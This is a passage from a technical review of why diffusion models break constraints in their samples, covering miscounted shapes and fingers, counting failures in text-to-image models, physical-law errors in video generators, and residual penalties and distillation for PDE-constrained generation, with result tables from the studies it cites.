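D_A = 1/(1 + exp(−(x_A − x_B)/t²)),

and its estimate for B is 1 − D_A. The two always add up to 1, so evidence for an object at A is also evidence against one at B. The best denoiser that treats each place separately returns

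D_A = 1/(1 + exp(−(2x_A − 1)/(2t²)))

for A, and the same formula with x_B for B.

At noise level t = 0.3, the ideal estimates for a state with x_A = 0.9 and x_B = 0.7 are 0.90 and 0.10, so the object at B fades. The separate estimates are 0.99 and 0.90, so both objects grow stronger. The separate denoiser fills each place half the time, independently of the other, so a quarter of its pictures contain two objects and another quarter contain none.

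Training rarely exposes this mistake, because noise lifts an empty place to 0.7 or more only about 1% of the time at this level.

The experiments of Kamb and Ganguli and of Lu and colleagues, described earlier, support part of this account by showing that networks often rely mainly on nearby pixels. But networks also use the rest of the picture. In the drawings that Fu and colleagues used, a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appear in two thirds of the pictures, never more than once, and no picture is empty. If a network scattered shapes independently with the right average frequency, the number of each would follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2/3. About 37% of its drawings would then contain a duplicate and another 14% would be empty, so 51% would break these rules. The trained model broke them in less than 4% of its drawings, so it coordinated the shapes most of the time.

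The step in which two candidates both become objects is still a conjecture. One could test it by adding a faint second object to a noised real picture and checking whether the sampler finishes both objects or removes one. Aithal and colleagues' mode interpolation is a competing explanation for duplicated shapes.

### Three data sets and their counters

Fu and colleagues measured miscounts in three settings where they knew which counts were allowed:

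- **Shapes:** 30,000 drawings with white triangles, squares and pentagons on black.
- **Objects:** 30,000 computer-rendered pictures of a mug, an apple and a clock on a wooden table. As with the shapes, a picture has at most one of each and is never empty. Each object comes in ten versions.
- **Hands:** the 5,050 photographs of hands with five visible fingers.

They trained the model for shapes from scratch on pixels. For the other two, they started from the pretrained face model, which generates latents.

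Separate networks then counted the objects in the generated pictures. The team trained the network for drawings on over 400,000 examples with zero to three copies of each shape, so that it could recognise violations. It counted more than 99.9% of generated drawings correctly. They built the counter for mugs, apples and clocks in the same way.

Counting fingers in the generated images of hands required two networks. The first discarded images too distorted to count and agreed with human judgments over 96% of the time. The second located fingertips with over 99% accuracy. Three people checked both networks on 500 generated images. Because the second network counts only fingertips, a hand with two thumbs and three other fingers passes as correct, so the rates below leave out some impossible hands.

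The table gives the percentage of samples with a wrong count when sampling starts from pure noise. First-order and second-order are two ODE solvers, and the second-order solver follows the curve of the path more closely. The last two columns show the share of hands too distorted to count and the miscounts as a share of the remaining hands.

| Sampler | Steps | Shapes | Objects | Hands | Uncountable hands | Miscounts among countable hands |
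|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order ODE | 25 | 3.47 | 9.95 | 12.95 | 18.06 | 15.8 |
| First-order ODE | 50 | 2.79 | 9.27 | 13.85 | 12.51 | 15.8 |
| First-order ODE | 100 | 2.32 | 8.90 | 14.55 | 10.63 | 16.3 |
| Second-order ODE | 25 | 3.81 | 8.19 | 14.48 | 9.33 | 16.0 |
| Second-order ODE | 50 | 2.86 | 7.95 | 15.99 | 7.22 | 17.2 |
| Second-order ODE | 100 | 2.24 | 7.89 | 15.43 | 8.94 | 16.9 |
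| Ancestral | 1,000 | 0.64 | 4.99 | 10.75 | 2.39 | 11.0 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that miscounts become more common as objects become more complex, from triangles to apples to fingers. That may be true, but the experiments also differ in other ways. The shape model worked on pixels and the others on latents, and the hand model had a sixth as many training pictures. Hands also follow a different rule, which allows only one count.

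### What steps, solvers and starting noise contribute

Coarse steps cause some of the miscounts. Increasing the number of first-order steps from 25 to 100 removed a third of the miscounts in shapes and a tenth of those in objects. The second-order solver lowered the rate for objects slightly further, but that rate barely changed between 50 steps (7.95%) and 100 (7.89%), so smaller steps would probably not bring it much below 7.9%. The rate for shapes was still falling at 100 steps, so its lower limit is less clear.

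The team also started the sampler from training pictures with maximum noise added, which removes the error in the starting distribution. Each cell shows the miscount rate first from pure noise, then from noised pictures.

| Sampler | Shapes | Objects | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order ODE, 100 steps | 2.32 → 1.56 | 8.90 → 8.04 | 14.55 → 14.29 |
| Second-order ODE, 100 steps | 2.24 → 1.41 | 7.89 → 7.89 | 15.43 → 15.06 |
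| Ancestral, 1,000 steps | 0.64 → 0.63 | 4.99 → 4.98 | 10.75 → 10.82 |

The better start removed about a third of the ODE samplers' miscounts in shapes. By Pidstrigach's theorem, a wrong start can't cause miscounts on its own, so it must have acted together with another error. For example, it may have led the sampler to states where the network predicts poorly.

The black background may explain why the starting noise matters so much for shapes. The model used a standard noise schedule, whose highest level is about 157 in the notation used here. If pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, as is usual, a black picture 128 pixels wide has a length of 128 as a vector. Even at the highest noise level, such a picture therefore lowers the overall brightness by about 0.8 standard deviations. Pure noise lacks this shift, so sampling from it starts too bright. The choice of starting noise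 hardly affected ancestral sampling, probably because the fresh noise added during sampling gradually replaces the initial noise.

For objects, the second-order rate stayed at 7.9% with more steps and with a better start, which suggests that learning error is the main cause of the remaining errors. Yet ancestral sampling cut the rate to 5.0% with the same network. It also took ten times as many steps as the longest ODE run, but since extra steps didn't lower the second-order rate, its fresh noise seems to matter more here, perhaps because the noise gives the network more chances to remove an extra object. For shapes and hands, the table can't separate the effect of fresh noise from that of more steps. Running the ODE sampler for 1,000 steps, or ancestral sampling for 100, would help separate them.

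### Why more steps seemed to make hands worse

With first-order steps, the share of miscounted hands rose from 12.95% at 25 steps to 14.55% at 100. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra steps may overfit local inconsistencies in complex images, but they don't test this.

Most of the increase occurred because the extra steps made more hands clear enough to count. The miscount rate is a share of all generated hands, but only countable hands can be recorded as miscounted. The extra steps reduced the share of uncountable hands from 18.06% to 10.63%. Among countable hands, miscounts rose only from 15.8% to 16.3%, which is about one standard error. The share of all generated hands that were countable and had five fingers rose from 69% to 75%.

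The hands that became countable may also have been harder cases. If the finger counts of the other hands did not change, about 22% of the newly countable hands had the wrong number of fingers, compared with 16% of the others. Hands that are barely clear enough to count may often have a missing or extra finger.

With the second-order solver, miscounts among countable hands rose from 16.0% at 25 steps to 17.2% at 50, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, the network that classifies hands as countable is wrong on up to 4% of images. If those errors vary with the sampler, they could produce a difference of this size.

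### Miscounts and FID

The same selection effect explains why samples with better (lower) FID contained more miscounts. Across the six ODE settings for hands, FID had a correlation of −0.91 with the miscount rate and 0.998 with the share of uncountable hands. Settings that produced fewer mangled hands improved FID but also left more hands that could be miscounted.

For objects, where nearly every picture is clear enough to count, the correlation between FID and miscounts was +0.88. Adding ancestral sampling changed the correlations to 0.49 for objects and 0.06 for hands. These correlations come from very few settings, so adding one can change them substantially. FID is therefore a poor guide to miscounts, even for choosing between samplers of the same model.

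### Generating an outline with each hand

Fu and colleagues reduced miscounts by training a diffusion model to generate each photograph together with a mask, a simple picture that marks which pixels belong to the hand. They used an existing segmentation model to make the masks for the training photographs.

At 100 first-order steps, the share of uncountable hands fell from 10.63% to 2.29%, and the share of miscounts fell from 14.55% to 10.51%. Among countable hands, the miscount rate fell from 16.3% to 10.8%, about the same as with ancestral sampling and no masks.

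This method does not force the mask to show five fingers. It may help because a mask contains no skin texture or lighting, so the number of fingers accounts for more of what the network has to predict. But the model with masks also trained for 120,000 steps, compared with 80,000 for the ordinary one, because the team thought doubling the number of latent channels made extra training necessary. Training the ordinary model for 120,000 steps would show how much of the improvement came from the masks.

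The method did not transfer well to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a large text-to-image model. After ordinary fine-tuning on the hands, 33.6% of its samples had the wrong count at 25 first-order steps. Adding masks lowered this to 28.4%, but raised the share of uncountable hands from 0.6% to 9.5%. Among countable hands, the miscount rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.3%. At 100 steps, masks increased the overall miscount rate from 36.3% to 41.5%. The team had trained only the input and output layers for the masks, so the rest of the network could not adapt to them.

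### When the prompt asks for a number

Captions in ordinary training data are often vague or wrong about numbers. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) made sure the number in every caption was correct by building the pictures to match. They pasted 1 to 50 copies of a line drawing, such as a koala, at random positions on a grey background without overlaps. The drawings covered 250 kinds of animals, foods and other things.

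They fine-tuned three pretrained text-to-image models on 1,000 to 500,000 of these pictures and tested them on rabbits, which were absent from the fine-tuning pictures. They checked the results with an automatic counter that was 99.78% accurate on rabbit pictures they had assembled themselves.

FLUX.1-dev, the largest of the three models with 12 billion parameters, drew the requested number of objects only 20% of the time after training on 5,000 images. Its accuracy was 78% for the lowest numbers, up to about ten, but less than 4% for numbers above 30. Exact accuracy also stayed below 23% on the training data, so the problem was not limited to unfamiliar subjects.

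Fine-tuning FLUX on 1,000 pictures reduced its average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3, but fine-tuning on 500,000 did no better, with an average error of 4.5. Model size had no consistent effect either. With 5,000 pictures, models with 2.5, 8 and 12 billion parameters had average errors of 4.4, 3.7 and 4.3.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment is too narrow to support their conclusion that the limitation is inherent to the diffusion architecture. They trained only small add-on matrices, a method called LoRA, and left the original weights unchanged. Training also stopped after at most 10,000 steps of 64 pictures, or 640,000 pictures. That is 640 passes through the smallest data set but only 1.3 through the largest, so the model had little opportunity to benefit from the extra data. The three models also differ in design and pretraining as well as in size.

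### Why the starting noise overrides the number

The team then generated 300,000 pictures by combining each of 100 starting noises with the same 3,000 prompts. When 30 to 50 objects were requested, each noise tended to produce a particular number of objects, regardless of the number requested. One noise tended to produce 23 objects and another 40. These tendencies were the same in a model trained on 100,000 pictures as in one trained on 5,000.

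Images generated from the same noise also had objects in nearly the same places under different prompts. For one noise, Zhao and colleagues grouped the images by number of objects and found the typical object positions in each group. Between groups that differed by one object, usually over 90% of the positions stayed almost the same.

With an ODE sampler, an exact model would also get its layout from the starting noise, but it would fill only as many positions as the prompt requested. The error in these experiments was that the requested number had too little influence on how many positions the model filled. This is the closest evidence for the idea that a count emerges from separate local decisions, although it doesn't show what happens when two particular candidates compete.

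Another of their tests suggests why training doesn't correct this. They added noise to a picture of rabbits, gave the fine-tuned FLUX model a prompt with each number from 1 to 50, and checked which prompt led to the smallest denoising error. The correct number did so only 3.3% of the time, barely above the 2% expected by chance. Once the rabbits are visible through the noise, the network can draw them without using the number in the prompt. That number can help much only when the noise is high, so ignoring it adds little to the average loss.

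### Putting the layout into the noise

Choosing the objects' positions in advance worked best. For a request for 30 rabbits, a program selects 30 separate boxes and changes the starting noise inside each one. The team tried three ways of marking the boxes and fine-tuned FLUX with each. The table shows how often the images had exactly the requested number of objects.

| Starting noise | 1–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | Above 30 | All |
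|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 20.0% |
| A smooth bump added in each box | 86.7% | 62.0% | 30.0% | 12.4% | 39.2% |
| The same patch of noise in every box | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.6% | 63.8% | 81.0% |
| Noise in each box scaled down to a tenth | 87.8% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 75.0% | 85.3% |

Because the program does the counting here and the network only draws one rabbit in each marked box, the result shows that the network can draw dozens of separate objects, but not that it learned to count. The methods with the most accurate counts also produced less natural objects, whereas people who compared 500 pairs of pictures found no loss of quality with the smooth bumps.

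Marking boxes also helped in more realistic scenes with two to six objects, where the bumps raised accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%.

Remedies helped little when the network still determined the objects' positions. On the rabbits, the default strength of classifier-free guidance gave 20.0%, and no other strength tested did better. Using the same noise for every picture in a training batch gave about 20.4%, spending more of the training on high noise levels gave 25.0%, and listing every object separately in the prompt gave 25.8%.

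### Training from scratch on one to ten spheres

Fine-tuning a large model makes it hard to tell what the model learned from which data. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) trained smaller models from scratch on rendered pictures of one to ten identical spheres. The models received the requested number as a simple code instead of text, so misunderstood language cannot explain the errors. Compression didn't cause them either, because 99.97% of real pictures kept the correct count after encoding and decoding.

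Accuracy fell and then recovered as the amount of training data grew. With 2,000 training pictures, the models nearly always produced the right number of objects because they copied those pictures. With 10,000 or 50,000, accuracy fell sharply because there were too many pictures to copy but too few to learn the rule from. Accuracy recovered with 100,000 pictures, and a U-Net reached 96%. Networks with 40, 90 and 200 million parameters all followed this pattern.

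The FLUX experiments showed no such improvement, even though the largest data set in each study had about 10,000 pictures per number. One likely reason is that the sphere models had more training. Training updated all their weights for up to 20,000 steps of 2,048 pictures each, or about 400 passes through the largest data set. These models also only had to count to ten.

The accuracy of the models trained on 10,000 pictures peaked after about 2,000 steps and then declined, mostly because the generated pictures contained too few spheres. The pictures remained sharp and the training loss kept falling, but the loss on held-out pictures rose, a sign of overfitting. The local account doesn't predict this shortage, because independent decisions at A and B would add an object as often as they omitted one. Generated pictures with fewer than five spheres were closest to training pictures, so the networks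 may have started to memorise pictures with those counts first.

### Rare numbers or crowded scenes?

Small numbers are much more common than large ones in web captions, and Stable Diffusion 3 is more accurate on small numbers. Rarity may not cause the errors, though, because larger numbers also make pictures more crowded. To separate the two effects, Jeong and colleagues compared training on equally many pictures of each count with training on data in which single spheres were 7.5 times as common as groups of ten. The imbalance mattered much less than the size of the data set. Even with balanced data, a U-Net trained on 10,000 pictures drew one sphere correctly every time and ten spheres 44% of the time.

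They then placed the spheres in a ring of ten sectors, one per sector, always filling the sectors in order from the first. Accuracy rose substantially, which the team attributes to a simpler spatial layout. But this layout also removes the need for coordination between sectors. The seventh sector contains a sphere exactly when the requested number is seven or more, so the network can fill it correctly without using information about the other sectors. A better control would put the spheres in randomly chosen sectors, which would keep the layout simple but still require coordination.

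Zhao and colleagues found a similar benefit when they filled a fixed grid from the top left. Exact accuracy rose from 18–20% to 36–53%, depending on the model, but their grid leaves the same ambiguity.

### Combinations missing from the training data

In a further experiment, Jeong and colleagues gave the spheres ten possible colours and withheld some combinations of colour and number. The training images might include three blue spheres and five red ones, for example, but never three red ones. The more combinations they withheld, the less often the models produced them correctly, and larger data sets helped only partly. When half the combinations were missing, the models typically drew one sphere too many or too few.

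Errors on combinations missing from the training data differ from other miscounts because even an exact model of that data has no defined output for those combinations. To produce three red spheres when the training data contain none, a network has to treat colour and number as independent, but the absence of that combination contradicts their independence. These errors therefore show a limit on generalisation rather than a violated constraint.

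The team also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 captioned pictures for each of two tasks, counting and relative position. Training loss fell on both tasks. Accuracy improved for relative position but declined for counting, even though the test reused the training prompts.

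## Do more data and larger models remove the violations?

More training data and larger networks usually make violations rarer in situations that the data cover. The improvement can stall before the violations disappear, as it did with FLUX's counting and the turbulence model's energy spectrum. Outside the range of the data, there may be no improvement.

### Why valid examples reveal little about the boundary

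More training examples fill the gaps inside the allowed set C, but a model can still learn where C ends only from the absence of examples outside it. A small rate of violations barely changes the training objective. If a model is perfect except that 1% of its samples violate the constraint, it gives each valid example 99% of the correct probability density, which lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 0.01.

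At low noise, the network is also trained on almost no inputs outside C. At t = 0.01, noise would have to be ten standard deviations from zero to push a training example 0.1 beyond the boundary. The network's estimates outside C therefore depend on how it extrapolates, including its tendency to smooth over sharp jumps.

Naderiparizi, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be so Negative!*, compared training on more valid data with training on labelled invalid samples. Their first data set contained points spread evenly over alternate squares of a checkerboard, and a point in any other square was a violation. They trained ordinary diffusion models on 1,000 to a million valid points.

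Their own method, Gen-neG, starts from the model trained on 1,000 points. It generates samples, uses a program to label each one valid or invalid, and trains a classifier to estimate V(x, t), the probability that a noisy state x came from a valid sample. It then changes the score to

score(x, t) + gradient of log V(x, t).

With a perfect classifier, this is the score of the model's valid samples, so it has the same effect as discarding every invalid sample. One round of the method produced fewer violations than any of the ordinary models, including the one trained on a million points.

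The comparison somewhat favors the method, because each classifier learned from 100,000 labelled samples and had about as many parameters as the denoiser. But the largest ordinary data set had ten times as many points, which suggests that labels on invalid samples provided information that more valid points did not. The experiment did not test whether a larger network would have made better use of the million points.

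Longer training on the original 1,000 points also reduced violations, but it made the model fit held-out points much worse. The network could evidently represent sharper boundaries, but it learned them by overfitting. A low violation rate on a small data set can therefore indicate memorisation, as it did for the models that Jeong and colleagues trained on 2,000 pictures of spheres.

### How many labelled samples help

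Naderiparizi and colleagues also generated traffic scenes with 12 vehicles each. A scene broke the rules if any vehicles overlapped or left the road. The ordinary model did this in 29.3% of its scenes, and one round of Gen-neG reduced the rate by an amount that depended on the number of labelled samples:

| Labelled samples | Scenes with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 24.5% |
| 40,000 | 20.3% |
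| 80,000 | 18.2% |
| 400,000 | 17.5% |
| 800,000 | 17.2% |

Increasing the number of labelled samples from 80,000 to 800,000 lowered the violation rate by only one percentage point. A second round of labelling, using samples from the improved model, lowered it by another five points, to 12.2%. New labels seem to help most when they cover the mistakes the current model still makes.

The team then trained a single new network to reproduce the combined model's scores, a method called distillation, and the rate fell to 5.6%. They attribute the drop to known benefits of distillation. But they did not distil the original model as a control, so part of the drop may have come from the extra training.

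### Simulated laws of motion

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scale can also lead a model to discover a physical law. It used simulated videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a parabola. The models generated each video from its first three frames, which determine the rest. The team trained models with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos of each kind.

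Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training data, errors fell with more data and larger models. For constant motion, the average velocity error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and data set to 0.012 with the largest. The paper calls this generalisation perfect, but the measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos, so the measurement can't distinguish exact obedience to the law from small deviations.

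For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error inside the range. Neither more data nor a larger model consistently reduced this error. The middle-sized model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as the data grew, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better.

As with the missing combinations of colour and number, an exact model has no defined output here, so these failures are not quite violations of a constraint in the training data.

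An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows the ambiguity. They trained a model on videos of slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), then gave it opening frames of a ball moving at a speed in between. The generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two trained ranges. The training videos obey two rules: speed stays constant, and speed is never between 1.25 and 3.75. The opening frames already broke the second rule, so the model could return to familiar speeds only by breaking the first, the law of inertia.

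The training data's coverage mattered more than its amount. When the gap was narrower, the model mostly kept the speed constant. Filling in part of the gap also helped, even with the same total number of videos. In the collision experiment, the model predicted unseen combinations of speeds well when training examples surrounded them, but not when they lay outside the trained region.

Adding valid videos could even introduce a new error. A model trained on fast balls moving right made slow balls move too fast. After training that also included mirrored videos, in which fast balls moved left, the model sometimes reversed a slow ball's direction.

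### New combinations of familiar objects

Models handle new combinations of familiar objects better than unfamiliar speeds. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes in which a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object fell and collided. They kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos per combination. People judged whether each generated video looked physically wrong.

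| Parameters | Training combinations | Wrong, familiar combinations | Wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

More varied training data and larger models both clearly helped with new combinations. The more varied training sets also contained more videos, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The rate of wrong videos for familiar combinations was nearly constant, but more data might still reduce it, because the number of videos per combination stayed the same. FVD, the video counterpart of FID, again reflected violations poorly, improving by only 15% on new combinations as the share of wrong videos fell from 67% to 10%.

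Some of the remaining errors may come from missing information. Whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a difference of less than a pixel. The opening frame doesn't show that difference, so even a perfect model couldn't reliably predict the outcome.

### Which features a model keeps

Kang and colleagues also examined which familiar features a model preserves when it cannot preserve them all. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it opening frames with a red square, which turned into a ball. In 1,400 tests that set colour against shape, the models always kept the colour. Similar tests with other pairs of features showed that models were most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, velocity and shape.

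For colour, size and shape, this order matches how much of the object a change would affect. Recolouring an object changes all its pixels, halving its width removes three quarters of them, and rounding a square removes only its corners. This may partly explain the order, but it doesn't account for velocity's place in it.

The order may also explain why videos from large generators often fail to preserve an object's shape, but results from two-dimensional balls and squares alone are not enough to establish this.

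### How well current image generators count

Recent image generators respond more to large requested numbers than some older ones do, but they rarely draw the exact number. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked five openly available models for 2 to 30 everyday objects, and people counted the objects in the images without knowing how many had been requested. To check the counters' accuracy, the team included assembled pictures with known totals, which people counted exactly in 83% to 100% of cases.

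Because pictures rarely contain exactly the requested number of objects when that number is large, the team also tested whether requesting more objects at least produced more. They compared pairs of pictures made from the same starting noise and excluded pairs with equal counts. If the requested number had no effect, the picture with the larger request would contain more objects in about 50% of the remaining pairs.

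| Model | Larger request gave more, 2–8 | Larger request gave more, 12–25 | Exact count, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

Size alone does not explain the ranking. FLUX.2 [klein] has 4 billion parameters and did much better than FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion. The two best models both use a language model to encode the prompt, but they differ from the others in too many other ways to tell whether this is why they did better.

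The study also qualifies Zhao and colleagues' finding that the starting noise tends to determine the count. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, when the requested number was large, changing it but using the same noise preserved most of the layout but changed the count about as much as new noise did. Redrawing only the fine detail of the noise also preserved the layout and changed the count about two thirds as much. Zhao and colleagues studied a fine-tuned FLUX model, so each result may be right for the model tested.

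*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in commercial systems as the requested number of objects grows. It tested image generators from OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI, as well as Sora, on requests for 1 to 100 objects. On prompts with one kind of object, the best score was below 0.75 for up to 25 objects, and no system scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100.

These scores are 1 minus the relative counting error, with each detected object weighted by the detectors' confidence in it. A perfect picture would score only 0.75 if every detection had a confidence of 0.75, so the scores are not shares of correct pictures. Half the prompts also asked for flaws such as blur or overlapping objects. The automatic scores are less reliable above 50 objects, because even people disagreed more about those counts.

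The commercial results are also partly out of date. The team collected them between January 2025 and July 2026, and the OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, so the results can't show how well the newest systems count.

### Physical motion in commercial videos

Commercial video generators draw the requested objects more reliably than they make them move correctly. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which breaks each prompt into questions about the video, Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 for objects but only 0.68 to 0.78 for actions and physics. Both did much better than the open models Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-14B. The physics scores are averages over questions, so they don't give the share of videos that break a physical law. The benchmark's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, even when people answered the questions.

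A correct video is not always evidence that a model has learned the relevant law. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that the prompt may already describe the outcome, such as an apple falling. But in the experiments with simulated balls, the model had to predict the motion from the opening frames.

A commercial system's score is also hard to attribute to diffusion. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) notes that leading commercial video models are closed-source, so outsiders can't examine their training data or sampling. A service might rewrite prompts, or generate several candidates and discard the worst. Some video generators also combine diffusion with other methods. MAGI-1, which *PVBench* (2026) lists as an autoregressive model, generates a video in pieces, using diffusion to produce each one based on the earlier ones. A better score for a newer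 product could therefore come from a larger diffusion model, better data or a different overall design.

### When a lower violation rate is enough

A lower violation rate is enough when someone can check the samples and discard the bad ones. At the traffic model's original rate of 29.3%, a valid scene takes 1.4 attempts on average, which is tolerable for making training data offline. A teacher can check each picture in a counting worksheet. An automatic checker is less dependable. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), a vision-language model answered 97% of yes-or-no questions about counts correctly, but it accepted the right count and rejected all others for only 90% of the pictures.

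A self-driving car has no time for repeated attempts, so it would have to generate several candidates at once. If failures were independent, it would need 17 candidates at a violation rate of 29.3%, or 8 at 5.6%, to keep the chance that all of them fail below one in a billion. But failures are unlikely to be independent, because a difficult junction can make most candidates fail together.

Longer outputs also have more chances to break a rule. When Naderiparizi and colleagues generated human movement, the body sank below the ground in 7.84% of frames, but 27.66% of complete movements contained at least one such frame. A model that makes fewer errors per frame can still produce a larger share of faulty videos if its videos are longer.

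Testing alone cannot guarantee that a model will never violate a constraint, even if violations are rare. If a model produces no violations in N independent samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true violation rate is about 3/N, so ruling out a rate above one in a million at that confidence level takes about 3 million samples with no violations. The result applies only to the kinds of input tested.

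Discarding bad samples can enforce an equality constraint only up to some tolerance. A generated flow with a small divergence may be good enough for an animation, but a solver that assumes exactly zero divergence needs a corrected field. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators learn regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. A larger model trained in the same way can reduce the residual, but its training does not force the residual to be exactly zero.

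## What do the attempts to enforce constraints show about the cause?

A repair can remove all violations without correcting the error that caused them. Projection is the clearest example because it moves a sample to the nearest allowed point. Christopher and colleagues prove that their projection method satisfies any convex constraint (one whose allowed set contains the straight line between any two of its points) regardless of the score the network has learned, so the guarantee would hold even for an untrained network.

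Repairs reveal more about the cause when they change only the network or only the sampler, or when the researchers know the exact score.

### Penalising the residual in training

Bastek and colleagues change only the network, by adding the residual r to the training loss:

λ(t)·||D(x_t, t) − x_0||² + (c/(2·s(t)²))·||r(D(x_t, t))||².

The first term is the usual squared error with a weight λ(t). In the second term, s(t)² is the variance of the fresh noise that ancestral sampling adds at that noise level, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Because s(t) shrinks towards the end of sampling, the penalty is strongest at low noise. The method changes training but not sampling. Each training step adds noise to an example, computes the clean estimate and its residual, and adjusts the network to reduce both terms.

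The test case was Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through porous rock. Each of the 10,000 training examples pairs a map of the rock's permeability with one of the fluid's pressure. With the same network design and the same 100 sampling steps, the penalty reduced the average residual by around two orders of magnitude. Training took about 16 hours with the penalty and 13 without it. The penalised model eventually predicted held-out examples about as well as the ordinary one, and it overfitted less.

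Both models used the same sampler, so coarse steps alone cannot explain most of the ordinary model's residual. The network was not too small either. Huan and colleagues' constrained training, described earlier, also made a network far more accurate without changing its size. The more likely cause is the squared error, which gives very little weight to the fine-grained errors that derivatives magnify. Bastek and colleagues suggest that the residual could help even with unlimited data, because it constrains derivatives.

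However, a penalised network can also learn to cancel a sampling error. When the data lie on a circle, a last step from t = 0.1 leaves even an exact model's samples 0.005 inside it. A penalty would push the denoiser's estimates outwards, which would make the samples more valid even though the estimates became less accurate.

The penalty helped much less with designing stiff structures. In this task, the model generates a layout of material and its displacement under a load, and the residual measures whether the forces balance. The table includes CoCoGen, which corrects the state during sampling without changing the network. Volume error is the average deviation from the requested amount of material.

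| Method | Residual, familiar supports | Residual, new supports | Volume error, familiar | Volume error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.00186 | 0.00197 | 2.93% | 2.80% |
| CoCoGen | 0.00151 | 0.00156 | 4.00% | 3.64% |
| Penalty in training | 0.00124 | 0.00129 | 2.25% | 1.91% |

About two thirds of the residual remained. The team also penalised wrong volumes, so the lower volume error is not a side effect of better physics. The designs became very slightly less stiff. On familiar supports, their median flexibility rose from 0.2% below that of a conventional optimiser's designs to 0.06% above it. The experiment does not show why the penalty worked so much better on Darcy flow.

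### The objection about averages

The penalty acts on the denoiser's estimate. The ideal estimate is an average of possible samples, and this average can violate a nonlinear constraint even if every sample satisfies it. In Darcy flow, for example, the flow rate is the permeability times the slope of the pressure. A permeability of 1 with a slope of 2 gives a flow of 2, and so does a permeability of 2 with a slope of 1. Averaging the two cases gives a permeability of 1.5 and a slope of 1.5, whose product is 2.25 instead of 2. The penalty can therefore be positive even when the denoiser's estimate is ideal.

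A strong penalty can make every sample valid and still produce the wrong distribution. Suppose the data are +1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%, and the penalty is so strong that the denoiser must always return one of these two values. The denoiser then minimizes the squared error by returning the more probable one. At high noise that is +1 for practically every state, so the sampler pulls nearly all paths towards +1 before the noise is low enough to show which value they should reach. Solving the sampling equation exactly with this denoiser gives only valid samples, but 1.8% of them are −1 instead of 10%.

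Bastek and colleagues recognised the conflict, so they reduced the penalty at high noise. They also tried evaluating the residual on an approximate sample, which a deterministic sampler produces from x_t in two steps. They prove that the conflict disappears if the score is perfect and the penalty acts on real samples. In practice, penalising averages gave a lower residual on Darcy flow than penalising approximate samples. The model trained with approximate samples initially matched the ordinary model's test loss more closely, but its training took 69% longer than ordinary training, compared with 23% longer for the penalty on averages.

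In their experiment with points on a circle, increasing the penalty's weight moved the samples closer to the circle but eventually bunched them together. A model trained on the residual alone put all its samples at one point. That point satisfied the constraint almost exactly, and nothing in the loss rewarded the model for covering the rest of the circle.

### Penalising finished samples through distillation

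*Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained Generation* answers the objection by applying the penalty to finished samples:

1. Train an ordinary model, called the teacher.
2. Draw starting noise z and run the teacher's ODE sampler for 100 steps to get a sample x_0.
3. Train a second network, the student, to go from z to x_0 in a single pass. If S(z) is its output, the loss is ||S(z) − x_0||² + λ·||r(S(z))||².

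An optional refinement then adjusts the starting noise to reduce the student's residual further.

The table gives the squared residual as a percentage of the ordinary model's. The first row is the team's rerun of Bastek and colleagues' penalty. The guidance in the second row nudges each noisy state in the direction that reduces the residual of the clean sample estimated from it.

| Method | Darcy flow | Burgers' equation | Poisson equation | Helmholtz equation |
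|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on averages | 78% | 119% | 65% | 54% |
| Guidance based on averages | 68% | 77% | 52% | 86% |
| Distillation with penalty | 14% | 35% | 3% | 3% |
| Same, with refinement | 9% | 13% | 2% | 2% |

On Darcy flow, distillation without the penalty left the squared residual at 104% of the teacher's, so the penalty produced the improvement. The reduction to 14% is also in the squared residual, so the typical residual was still 38% of the teacher's.

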